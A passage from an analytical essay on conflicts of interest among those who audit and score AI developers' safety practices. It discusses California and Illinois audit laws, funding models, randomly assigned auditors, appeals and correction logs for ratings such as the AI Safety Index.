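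A ban on consulting would also mean losing useful advice. Under such a rule, SaferAI could not have both advised G42 and rated it. SaferAI's researchers know a lot about what weak frameworks lack, and some companies would write worse frameworks without their advice. If raters can consult but must disclose it, companies still get the advice, but readers have to decide how far to discount the rating. For a score that regulators or investors rely on, separating the two jobs seems worth losing the advice.

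### Rules for AI auditors in December 2026

US lawmakers have concentrated on the people who audit AI developers, not on those who publish scores.

| Measure | Status | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Does it cover scorers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Law; state designation is optional for auditors | The company, if it wants an audit | The company may pay market rates | Only if they audit compliance with state law |
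| California AB 1405 | Law; auditors must register from 2029 | The company, if it wants an audit | Usually the company | Only if they audit compliance with state law |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audits from 2028 | Tam mentions no rule | Tam mentions no rule | It concerns compliance audits of developers |
| White House accord | Voluntary; auditors due by 31 December 2026 | Each company | Each company | No |
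| California expert report | Recommendations of November 2026 | Possibly the state | Companies, with a surcharge on fees | Its proposals concern auditors |

CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* has a misleading headline. Neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 requires a developer to have an audit. (A separate law, SB 1119, does require child-safety audits for operators of companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.)

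SB 813 lets the state designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), allows them to accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company they assess, but not payment that depends on the result. They must also report changes in their funding each year. These rules prevent a company from paying extra for a good report, but still let it hire a different auditor next time.

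CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes one earlier draft in which certification gave a developer a defence against lawsuits for harm, and another in which courts would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but does not decide the case. This change probably makes auditors more independent in practice, because a company has less to gain from finding a lenient one.

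AB 1405 has stricter conflict-of-interest rules, summarised in Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or take on an audit when a financial or business interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They may not assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the company in the previous 12 months. They must describe the limits of each audit and keep their records for at least ten years. CalMatters' digest of the bill adds that auditors may not negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. The state can remove violators from its register.

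Both laws apply to audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. The AI Safety Index and the SaferAI study are not such audits, so their scorers apparently do not have to register. If SaferAI's study did count, the rule against reviewing one's own work could have been a problem for its rating of G42. The rules would probably let an auditor help write a standard and then sell audits under it, as Tumeryk does with scores.

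Illinois goes further and will require developers to have annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to Tam in *United States*. Companies won't be free to skip the audit in a bad year, but they will keep their influence over the auditor unless the state also controls who appoints or pays the auditor.

Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House accord. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes a White House statement that the signatories will have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They are due to hire their auditors a month earlier, so an auditor hired in December will start before the deadline for the standards it might be expected to check. The companies also have a large say in those standards.

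California may change its rules again. Governor Gavin Newsom issued State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) in response to recent incidents involving AI agents. Mondaq reports that the order brought some deadlines forward by about a year. The state must now publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027. Newsom also asked a group of experts whether such organisations should work on site at leading developers and verify their safety frameworks and risk assessments. Scorers would benefit if the verifiers' findings became public, because they now have to take most of those documents on trust.

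The experts' report came out on 18 November. The Governor of California's press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), summarises the report's proposals, which include state safety standards and compulsory independent testing during training, development and deployment. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the experts also want the state to license auditors and consider assigning them to companies. These recommendations would become law only if the legislature passed them.

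### Public funding

Supporters of public or pooled funding don't want evaluators to depend on the companies they evaluate. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, says evaluators have told her they must be careful because they want companies to let them back in. METR's Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI developers.

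Governments could pay evaluators from taxes, but politicians might influence them instead. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have already made federal agencies less independent. A government that wants to promote its AI industry could cut the budget of a scorer that embarrasses it, while one that wants stricter regulation might prefer a pessimistic scorer. Taxpayers may also object to paying for checks on very profitable companies.

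The federation proposes a clearinghouse that would collect fees from AI companies and use them to support accredited auditors. No auditor would depend on one company's payments, and taxpayers would not have to cover the cost. Anthropic has endorsed the general idea of pooled funding. But the clearinghouse's fees would be optional, so it would have a reason to keep its largest contributors happy, since they could stop paying after a harsh report. A compulsory fee based on a company's size would avoid this, but it would require a law.

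California's experts suggest a surcharge on the fees companies pay auditors. The money would go to CalCompute, a public computing service, so companies would still pay for their own audits. The surcharge could discourage voluntary audits by making them more expensive.

For company scores, a donor or government could guarantee several years' funding and have no say over the results. The scorer would have less reason to please the funder until the money ran low. It would still need to publish the funder's interests, since a charity can care about the result as much as a company does.

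### Assigned auditors

An experiment on industrial pollution audits gives some evidence for assigning auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied 473 factories in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other people repeat some of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the researchers also paid these auditors for accuracy.

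Under the old system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit even when it was above it. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment cannot show how much random assignment would achieve without the central pool and the repeated measurements.

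Repeat measurements are the hardest part to copy for AI, because nobody can measure a company's chance of causing a catastrophe even once. Regulators could still have a second team rerun a sample of an auditor's tests or check whether staff records match the auditor's report. That would discourage auditors from misreporting facts, but not from being too optimistic about what the facts imply.

Critics of assignment can point out that few evaluators are qualified. If five organisations can do a certain test and the state picks one at random each year, each will evaluate a given company about once every five years and has little reason to please it. If only two can do it, each will return every second year on average and has more reason to please the company. Random assignment could also send cybersecurity experts to examine a biological risk. The state would need a list of evaluators for each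 subject, and whoever controls those lists would have considerable power over the results.

Companies may also cooperate less with an auditor they did not choose. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy the law, which makes deeper changes harder. This is a good reason to let companies hire additional evaluators for advice, but not to let them choose the evaluator whose verdict the public relies on.

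In an open letter, more than 200 researchers and evaluators have proposed a partial alternative in which companies give several evaluation groups the same access as in-house safety staff, and the groups keep full editorial control. A company might still choose all the groups, but it would find it harder to influence several at once, and the public could see where they disagreed.

Assignment would work differently for the AI Safety Index, because no company hires the Future of Life Institute to produce it. The institute selects the reviewers, and its own views about AI could influence whom it considers an expert. It could let a university or professional body choose some of the panel and report whether those reviewers' grades differ from the rest of the panel's.

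### Appeals

An appeal lets someone challenge a mark and get a decision from a person who did not assign it. It can correct simple errors that the rated company is best placed to notice, such as a missed document or an outdated policy. EU rules on credit ratings require agencies to inform an issuer at least one full working day before publication so that it can point out factual errors. SB 813 has procedures for suspending auditors but none for contesting an audit's findings.

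If only the rated companies can appeal, valid corrections can make a score less accurate. Suppose a score is the average of 60 marks, three of which are 25 points too high and three 25 points too low, so the errors cancel out. The company successfully appeals against the three low marks but has no reason to mention the high ones. Its score is now 1.25 points too high. Large companies would gain most, since they can afford staff to check every mark.

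Scorers can reduce this bias by accepting challenges from anyone, including competitors, employees and researchers, and by rechecking a random sample of marks that nobody has challenged. Competitors would have their own motives, but their evidence would be no harder to check than the company's. Letting anyone challenge a mark would cost more and could attract campaigns, so a scorer might accept only challenges that cite specific evidence.

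Companies might also use appeals to wear a scorer down. A nonprofit with a few researchers cannot argue for months about whether a policy "partially" or "moderately" addresses a criterion. It could correct factual errors before publication and print a company's objections to the scorer's judgements next to the score, without changing the score. Readers could then see, for instance, Mistral's argument that the AI Safety Index does not suit how the company develops models, and decide how much weight to give it.

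### Correction logs

A correction log lists every change to a mark, with the old and new values, the date, the reason, and who requested and approved it. It should also show the effect on the total and the grade. If five reviewers graded a domain in the AI Safety Index and one changed a C to a C+, the company's total would rise by only 0.01, but two such changes would restore OpenAI's C+.

With a log, outsiders could see whether appeals mostly raise scores and whether a scorer's funders win appeals more often than other companies. They could learn little from the number of corrections, because a scorer with 40 may have made more mistakes than one with two, or may have had more readers and taken their complaints more seriously. A high count could still look bad and tempt a scorer to fix mistakes silently, so funders or regulators have good reason to require logs from all scorers.

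Logs may also expose confidential evidence or discourage reviewers from changing their minds. A scorer could leave out reviewers' names and describe sensitive evidence in general terms, and an auditor could examine the full logs.

The log has to start with the first ratings, because one that started at publication would have missed the changes to China's data in *Doing Business*. A scorer could give an outside body a dated copy of the first ratings before anyone calculates the ranking. Anyone who wanted to protect a company's rank would then have to change the ratings before knowing that rank, or leave ratings that differ from the outside body's copy.
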